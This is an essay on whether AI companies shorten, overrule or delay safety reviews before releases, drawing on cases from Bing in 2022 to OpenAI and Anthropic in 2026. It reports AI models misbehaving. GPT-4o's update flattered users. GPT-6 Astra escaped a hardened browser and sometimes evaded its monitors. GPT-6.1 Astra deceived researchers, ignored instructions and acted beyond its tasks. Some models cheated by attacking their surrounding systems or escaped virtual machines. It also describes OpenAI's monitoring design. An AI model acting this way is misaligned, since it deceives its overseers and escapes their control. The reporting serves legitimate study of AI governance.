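In late 2022 Microsoft was preparing a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, hoping to take business from Google. It tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Bing users in India. The two companies had set up a joint safety board to review systems before release, but Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, summarising a New Yorker investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 and confirmed it only after the New Yorker published its article.

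Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. CryptoRank reports that Campbell didn't think the model itself posed a major risk, but wanted safety processes "we know are being followed reliably". That is a fair reason to care about a harmless breach, since people who get used to ignoring a board may also ignore it when a model is dangerous. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, also told jurors that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

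Microsoft launched the new Bing on February 7, 2023, a day after Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Some of Bing's early conversations were very strange, and Mollman (2023) reported that one left the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose "deeply unsettled". OpenAI had warned Microsoft to expect "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Similar problems had appeared during testing in November, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

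A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company was still testing the chatbot and collecting feedback. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns because the chatbot tended to go wrong in long ones. This case comes closest to a review being overruled, although OpenAI was a business partner and could not stop Microsoft's launch. More weeks of testing might not have helped much, since Microsoft already had evidence of the fault. It could have launched on the same day with the five-turn limit.

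Google was under even more pressure, because ChatGPT's success threatened its search business. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that one employee who tried Bard before its release had called it "a pathological liar", and that another had warned that its advice on scuba diving could get someone killed. Bloomberg also reported that in March, members of Google's AI governance team submitted a risk evaluation that found Bard wasn't ready, and that the team's leader, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior managers, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

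Bloomberg's account describes overruling, while Gennai's describes a review that worked as Google intended. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Google's reviewers, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, could only advise. Before the public could use Bard, Google's February advertisement included a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100bn in market value in a day. This was the best-known consequence of the rush and a large private cost, but it was unrelated to the dangers that worried Google's reviewers.

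### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was OpenAI's first big opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework, then in its original 2023 version. The framework required OpenAI to evaluate all its frontier models and let it release only those rated medium risk or lower with safeguards in place. It set no fixed time for the evaluations.

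The Washington Post reported in July 2024 (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that OpenAI's testers got one week. Three people told the Post that some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry so that OpenAI could meet a launch date set by its leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party.

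A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that the timing had been "squeezed" but that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had anticipated the problem in April and agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team also did practice runs, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

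OpenAI shortened the review but probably still complied with the framework. The fallback plan was a sensible precaution, and it makes the party look less reckless because OpenAI would have had something to launch either way. But the plan could only help with faults that testers found within the week. The Safety Advisory Group also had to judge the results in a hurry, and extra evaluators can't speed up that part of a review.

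Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and no later evidence suggests that the week of testing missed a catastrophic capability. Still, the preparedness team's representative told the Post that the team's reaction afterwards had been "Let's not do it again", and Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

### Days instead of months

Less than a year later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers even less time. Eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside said they now had just days for evaluations that used to take months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Some testers of o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. They attributed the hurry, which one of them called "reckless", to competition, including from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

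Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that OpenAI pointed to its automated tools and its testing of nearly finished models. Within days, OpenAI published the 2025 version of its framework, which relies mainly on automated tests and so treats the shorter reviews as normal. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson referred it to the new framework.

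Automation justifies some of the reduction in testing time. Testers had six months with GPT-4 partly because they were working out what to test, and a company can rerun a finished test on a new model very quickly. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also wrote that it had relatively little time, which supports the anonymous testers' account.

The same testers provided the best evidence in any of these cases that a longer review catches more. They said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a one-week review would presumably have missed them. Automated tests might now find those capabilities in a day, because people know to look for them. These tests are much less likely to catch new dangers that a model with new abilities might bring, because nobody has written tests for them yet.

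The Financial Times' sources also said that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. Changing a model after testing narrows the review, even if testers had plenty of time.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but did not publish the model card, its equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later. Google had promised governments that it would publish safety information about major new models. It said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments.

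Google could have finished its tests before the launch and written them up afterwards, so the late model card doesn't prove that it skipped review. But customers were already using the model, and outsiders couldn't check whether Google had tested it first. Calling a widely available model "experimental" is also like calling a new model an "update", because in both cases the company chooses the label that determines its obligations.

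### The ChatGPT update that users liked

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and four days later it started to withdraw it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please people. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI regretted the release, and a few days later its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained in detail how the update had got through review.

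OpenAI put each update through four kinds of check:

1. Automated tests measured the model's mathematics, programming, conversation and personality.
2. Experienced staff talked to the model at length to see whether anything seemed wrong. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks".
3. Safety tests covered mainly the harm a malicious user could do, along with sensitive questions about suicide or health. OpenAI would not launch a model that failed them.
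4. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI compared the versions by how often users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, which answers they preferred and how much they used the product.

The automated test results were generally good, and users in the A/B test liked the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy.

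OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's negative impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had done well in automated tests and user data. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the tests and data outweigh those impressions.

The way OpenAI trained the update made the user data especially unreliable. The model's reinforcement learning included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often like answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI then used thumbs up and thumbs down again to help judge the update, and a model that had learned to please users was likely to be rated well.

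OpenAI monitored the update for two days after the launch and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful statements. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many people the update hurt.

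According to OpenAI, the update went through the checks its process required, so the company didn't strictly skip review. Its account also doesn't mention shortening the review. The decision to launch comes closest to overruling review, but only loosely, because no committee had recommended against the launch and the testers' doubts had no formal weight. It mattered more that the rules for what could block a launch were narrow. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those tests mainly to track progress, not to block launches.

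OpenAI doesn't mention a rival or a fixed launch date. GPT-4o had received five major updates in its first year, so the company was moving quickly, but we have no evidence that anyone rushed this update to beat a competitor. The commercial pressure in this case was to please customers, which can distort a review even when nobody is in a hurry.

OpenAI made several changes:

- It would treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch.
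- It promised to block launches on the basis of testers' impressions or imperfect measurements, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It added sycophancy tests to its launch process.
- It planned to let some users volunteer to try certain updates early and comment on them directly.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The second change is the most important because it moves the burden of proof. Before April, OpenAI weighed testers' vague worries against good metrics. Under the new rule, such worries can be enough to stop a launch. OpenAI still decides when they are enough, and a company under pressure could rarely decide to stop a launch because of them.

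Supporters of iterative deployment can reasonably cite this case. Real users exposed the fault within days, the company repaired it remotely, and its review improved as a result. OpenAI itself concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. But its own testers had sensed the problem before the launch. OpenAI could have spent a week asking them what felt wrong and writing a test for it, whereas another week of the same A/B test would only have collected more thumbs up. A week's delay would probably have done little harm, since this was an upgrade to a product people already had.

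### Meta and xAI

In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had checked most new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for dangers to privacy, children and public debate. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated issues. Internal documents NPR had seen suggested Meta was considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

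Meta, which wanted to release features faster, is the clearest case of a company rewriting its rules, though the change mostly concerned app features, not frontier models. Automating the review of trivial changes could even improve review overall if it freed people to spend longer on serious ones. The danger is that the product team, which wants to launch, gives the answers that determine whether a person looks at the feature at all.

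Much less is known about reviews at Musk's company xAI, though its failures have been very public. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologised and blamed a change that had been active for 16 hours. The day after the posts, xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card, which it published only in August. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had missed its own deadline for finishing its safety framework, which was still a draft, so few settled rules applied to the launch.

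A worse scandal began around the end of 2025, when people used Grok to make sexual images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. X first restricted the feature to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that Grok's behaviour hadn't come up in the first week of Musk's trial against OpenAI, even though he was presenting himself as a defender of AI safety. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* recounts that he also testified that he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them.

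A tester could have found out in minutes that Grok would undress a person in a photograph. xAI either didn't check or checked and released the feature anyway. Neither possibility has much to do with a shortage of time, so xAI's race to catch up with larger rivals is a poor explanation for the failure.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August and filed an expanded complaint in October. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods, and that OpenAI's rushed review of GPT-4o was partly to blame.

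In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family alleges that Altman learned of Google's plans for May 14, 2024 and moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13. They allege that OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety work into one week, and that Altman "personally overruled" staff who asked for more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. The family also alleges that the rush led OpenAI to write contradictory instructions, under which the model had to refuse requests for help with self-harm but also assume that users meant well.

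OpenAI denied in November 2025 that it had caused Raine's death, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In early 2026, a judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by December 1, now before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would protect it from the stricter rules of product liability. The Raines' allegations about the review remain unproven.

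The lawsuits add less evidence about the week of testing than the same number of independent accounts would. The Raines cite "reports" for the one-week claim and quote the same remark about the launch party that appeared in the Washington Post. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed by another plaintiff in June, repeats both the remark and the claim that Altman overruled his safety team. The Post reported that leaders set the launch date and that employees complained, but it didn't report that Altman personally rejected a request for more time. If the cases reach trial, internal emails and sworn testimony could settle whether he did.

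The hurried tests in the Post's article also looked for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so another month of them might not have included any conversations with a distressed teenager. Raine died eleven months after the launch. By then OpenAI had changed the model and its instructions several times and had had plenty of time to discover the problem. That may make OpenAI's conduct look worse, but it weakens the link between his death and one week in May 2024. The sycophantic update can't have played a part, because OpenAI released it two weeks after he died.

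The family's strongest point about testing is that it was too narrow. OpenAI appears to have originally tested GPT-4o with single questions, and the model scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions. In later tests using conversations with several exchanges, which OpenAI published alongside GPT-5, GPT-4o scored 73.5%. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Testing longer conversations would probably have revealed a serious weakness before the launch, and it need not have taken months. Microsoft had learned more than a year before the launch that long conversations could make a chatbot misbehave.

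### Why haste is hard to blame

Journalists investigate releases that go wrong, and they often find that the company had been in a hurry. They have little reason to investigate a hurried release that went well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies make 40 releases after hurried reviews and 60 after full ones, and that 10% of each group cause a scandal. Reporters look into the ten scandals and find that four followed hurried reviews. Readers hear about those four but not the other 36 hurried releases, so haste seems to have caused the harm even though it made no difference.

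The public record could also err in the opposite direction, by leaving out the worst results of short reviews. News outlets report within hours that a chatbot has praised Hitler, but they may never report that a model helped a criminal write better fraudulent emails. Employees may also be afraid to talk. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI staff signed an open letter asking companies to free them from confidentiality agreements.

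The same factor can also make a release both rushed and harmful. As with the protein structures, companies rush their most promising releases the most. Bing's chatbot was both urgent and risky because it was a new kind of product, and a full review would not have removed all of that risk.

In several cases, someone had noticed the fault before the release. OpenAI warned Microsoft about Bing, Google's reviewers objected to Bard, and OpenAI's testers thought the ChatGPT update felt off. This suggests that companies would often gain more by listening to reviewers than by giving them another month. But reporters who look into a failure will nearly always find somebody who was worried, and staff surely also worry about launches that turn out fine. OpenAI could check how reliable such warnings are by counting how many models its testers said felt off, and how many of those later caused trouble.

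## Releases that were delayed or withdrawn for safety

AI companies sometimes delay a release because of safety warnings, and those cases test the claim that they can't wait. In the best-known early case, Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but held it back because it wanted more safety testing and feared setting off a race. It released Claude in March 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has since said that the wait was commercially expensive and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

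Nobody can check that, since Claude might not have caught on the way ChatGPT did, but it is plausible because being first seems to help most with a new kind of product. Anthropic later overtook OpenAI among the businesses that Ramp tracks, so the loss didn't extend to every market.

The later delays were shorter, and most of them held up a better version of something the company already sold.

| What the company held back | For how long | Stated reason | What rivals did meanwhile |
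|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | About three weeks | More safety tests | Moonshot launched Kimi K2 on the day OpenAI announced the delay |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Nine weeks, until Anthropic sold a similar model to everyone | Its skill at hacking | OpenAI released nothing that it rated above High for hacking |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 27 days from the announced slowdown to the first customers | Its skill at hacking | Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 two days before Astra |
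| OpenAI's frontier training, 2026 | Two weeks in the summer, then September 20 to October 1 | Weak containment and monitoring | Anthropic said it didn't need to pause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Cancelled | It fell short of OpenAI's safety bar | Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 |

The 2025 delay of OpenAI's open model probably cost the company little, because it planned to give the model away. Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model* reports that Aidan Clark, who oversaw the work, called the model's abilities "phenomenal" but said the bar for an open model was high. A high bar is sensible here because a developer can't recall published weights.

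### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was the first language model that could find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic gave it to selected organisations in April so they could repair their software first. It also published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which examines, among other things, how well the model could keep secrets. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

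Anthropic hasn't said how much revenue it gave up in those nine weeks. It kept selling its older models, and it was overtaking OpenAI on Ramp's count at about the time the restriction began. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes adoption of Fable 5 as relatively low. If so, the public may not have been desperate for the model, though its price or safeguards could also have deterred people.

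Anthropic could also wait because it was well ahead. Mowshowitz estimates that the jump from its previous best model to Mythos Preview was equivalent to several release cycles. Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict this delay, since a company with a big lead can be careful without losing it. The case is therefore little evidence of what a company does when a rival is a week behind.

### OpenAI slows Astra

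OpenAI was still dealing with July's Hugging Face attack when, on the evening of August 6, staff concluded they couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and it voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

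OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the July incident, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that smaller training jobs and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI took on a more lasting burden by expanding its monitoring, which had until then concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. Under the new system, which it described on August 18, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read. The system alerts staff to any likely breach of a critical security boundary, and they must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

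This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. eWeek describes that as giving up a fifth of a computing cluster, but the share is about a sixth, since every 100 chips doing monitored work need another 20 for monitoring. OpenAI doesn't monitor everything this way, so the share of its total computing power would be smaller. A spokesperson said the company wouldn't pass the cost directly to customers. The money would then have to come out of profit or research.

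OpenAI confirmed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating on September 1. In one assessment, the model had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. On September 3, OpenAI released Astra to organisations in its Daybreak Access program, with paying ChatGPT users to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

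### What the wait bought

Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also tested whether the models would cheat on very hard tasks by attacking the systems around them. Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra never did.

These are big improvements, but the delay doesn't account for all of them. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which go back to the earliest stage of training. The weeks in August more clearly led to stronger security and wider monitoring, and gave OpenAI time to test the safeguards.

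Astra was a step back from Sol in one important respect. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That may have been reasonable, but it means OpenAI was spending heavily on monitoring just as its models were getting better at avoiding it.

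Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports. By that test, 27 days might be enough for one model and far too little for another. But OpenAI both set the standard and decided when it had met it.

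### Rewriting the framework in the middle

On August 18 OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. It said the new version would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and better reflect what future models can do and where they run.

The old framework had worked rather well here, because its threshold gave OpenAI a reason to slow down before anyone outside the company could have demanded it. But OpenAI then released Astra without waiting for the new version. On September 1, two weeks after saying that it needed a broader approach, it judged the model's safeguards sufficient under the old framework. OpenAI therefore relied on a framework it considered out of date, though it had added controls that the framework didn't require.

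A company that changes its rules while a launch is pending invites suspicion. Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, but thinks the bar for doing so in response to a pending event should be much higher than it is. OpenAI's August changes tightened its controls, so his objection mostly doesn't apply to them.

### Anthropic's case for carrying on

On August 14, four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering the period up to July 15. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against what their developers intend, from "very low" to "low". It argued that it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report.

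Anthropic thought its models were unlikely to be good at covert action. It thought a model with dangerous aims would probably reveal them in its written reasoning or in testing, and that staff or monitors would probably stop it before it did catastrophic damage. Anthropic also argued more broadly that the benefits of carrying on outweighed the harms. It conceded that its work speeds up the whole field, because rivals train on its models' answers and its research spreads, but it counted its handling of Mythos Preview, its support for laws such as SB 53 and its openness about risks as benefits. Mowshowitz sees some merit in this argument but notes that Anthropic can't be objective about it.

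The argument for not pausing depends on the safeguards working, and Anthropic disclosed serious failures in the same report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The written reasoning of several models had also leaked into the grading during training, in about 5% of episodes for Mythos Preview. Grading a model's reasoning can train it to write reasoning that scores well, which makes that reasoning weaker evidence that the model isn't hiding anything.

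Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, since it could have kept much of it quiet. It judged the risk from the missing filters to be low and worried more that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere, which is a fairly good reason to pause and look for them. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked the company whether it would pause comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished reviewing its models' break-ins to outside systems.

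Anthropic was also making heavy internal use of a stronger model, which it called Model 2, and had no plans to release it. This doesn't count as a release delayed for safety, because the company told Axios that it often trains exploratory models it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). One AI analyst told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if everyone else slowed down.

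### METR's review

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR examined the section on AI that speeds up AI research, with access to a private version and a lot of other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July had been low. But Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as an early warning, and METR thought the models had plausibly crossed that threshold already.

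In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

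The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because the February version of Anthropic's policy attached its remaining promises to delay to models that could compress two years of progress into one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the evidence that Anthropic had crossed that threshold. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) also quotes a filing for Anthropic's share offering, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

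This evidence shows that the public wording was more reassuring than the private wording, but not that Anthropic should have paused in August, since METR agreed with the company that the risk was low. METR's review didn't test the arguments about misalignment, which mattered more to the case against pausing. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the whole report but hadn't.

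METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. The review still took place, but competition limited what the public could learn from it.

### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it resumed on October 1 and now runs its frontier training without a live internet connection. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company set its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, which is good evidence that containment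 needed strengthening.

Customers would hardly have noticed the pause, because OpenAI stopped its riskiest research for eleven days but kept launching products that were already finished. It launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on about the third day. A week later it introduced "dots", agents that run all the time (OpenAI, 2026, list of changes to Astra's system card).

OpenAI gave up more by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had planned to launch the model in October. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28, saying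 that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI's halted rollout is the clearest recent case of a review stopping a launch. Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to do harm.

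Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the underlying problem. His warning applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released within about seven weeks of the cancellation. OpenAI may have fixed the whole problem with GPT-6.1 or only the part its tests could detect. It would need to test GPT-6.2 in situations quite different from those tests to find out.

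### What the delays cost OpenAI

OpenAI has not published a figure for its losses from the delay. It wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November it said that pausing had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4m and $15m on computing power to investigate the July incident. That expense is separate from the losses caused by the delay, and it is small, since a company with $30bn in yearly revenue takes in $15m in under five hours.

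Not releasing GPT-6.1 in October hurt OpenAI's ranking only slightly. The record on Epoch AI's index normally rises by only about one point in 27 days. GPT-6 Astra still set a record when it was released, and after Fable 5.2 took first place in November, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it in about a week. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 in October, it might have been further ahead for a few weeks and perhaps avoided falling behind.

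OpenAI's reputation also suffered. When Astra came out, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind the pace of its rivals, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described a company trying to regain the initiative. But customers were evidently still willing to use OpenAI's models. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that within about a week of the launch, so many people were using Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. That fits the earlier evidence on customer loyalty.

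The delay may even have saved OpenAI the time and expense of replacing senior researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's worried researchers would have left without the delay. Several safety leaders had already gone.

### Sceptical readings

Some people doubt that safety was the real reason for these delays, and some suspect that companies call a model dangerous to advertise it. The timing of Astra's Critical rating suited OpenAI. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) points out that the rating was announced within hours of Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.1, when OpenAI had nothing of its own to sell yet. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield complained to the Science Media Centre that less changes the more AI companies talk about slowing down.

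Publicity explains the GPT-6.1 case less well, because few customers will be drawn to a company by hearing that its next agent deceived its own researchers. Some investors dislike such warnings too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites reporting in The Information that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom.

Another suspicion is that OpenAI paused because it was short of computing power. Siddiqui discusses Altman's talk of a voluntary pause alongside the freeze on Pro subscriptions, both of which became public in September. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by launching late, and it can use chips that aren't training a model to answer users' questions. A shortage probably made pausing easier, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a company that only wanted to save computing power wouldn't have chosen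 a monitoring system that uses so much of it.

Planned share offerings are a third possible motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic urged the leading laboratories to slow down or pause on June 4, days after it had reportedly filed in secret to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. A company in the lead gains if everyone stops, and one about to sell shares wants to look responsible. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing offerings in August, when one announced a pause and the other said it didn't need one, so the offerings don't explain either decision very well.

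The motive for a delay often doesn't matter when judging whether a company can wait without losing much business. Even if OpenAI delayed Astra for publicity, it kept its customers. A delay caused by a shortage of computing power is the exception, because a company with chips to spare would have lost more sales in the same 27 days.

### Why one short episode proves little

OpenAI's recovery shows that a delay need not be ruinous, but it is weak evidence for anything more general. The delays lasted weeks, and OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and plenty of other products to sell them. It also chose when to pause. If companies hold models back only when they can afford to, we won't see the delays that would have lost them a lot of money.

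We also don't know whether OpenAI would have had a clear lead in November, rather than a tie, if it hadn't stopped. Epoch AI's index measures what models can do, not how many customers each company lost, and neither company has published figures that would show this. Some of the losses from stopping may not have appeared yet, because the training runs that OpenAI held back longest in August were for future versions of Astra.

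## Whether a review inside the company can resist a launch date

When OpenAI delayed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1, its leaders acted on the safety findings. Reviewers find it harder to delay or stop a launch that the leaders want.

Reviewers usually work, through one or two layers of management, for the person who set the launch date, and that person influences their pay, budget and next job. The sales team can estimate the revenue lost to a week's delay, while the reviewers can only describe a harm that might happen. If the reviewers stop the launch, nobody can show that the harm would have happened, so even a year later it is hard to tell whether they were right.

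### How shortcuts become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a further problem in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to treat departures from its own standard as normal. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint sealed with rubber O-rings. Engineers had found damage to O-rings after several earlier flights, starting with the shuttle programme's second in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but those flights had returned safely, so the engineers studied the damage, worked out why it hadn't been fatal and classed it as an acceptable risk. When they later found worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted.

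The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather because cold made the boosters' O-rings less flexible. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was thin, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. Thiokol staff later testified that they had felt obliged to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when contractors normally had to prove it was ready.

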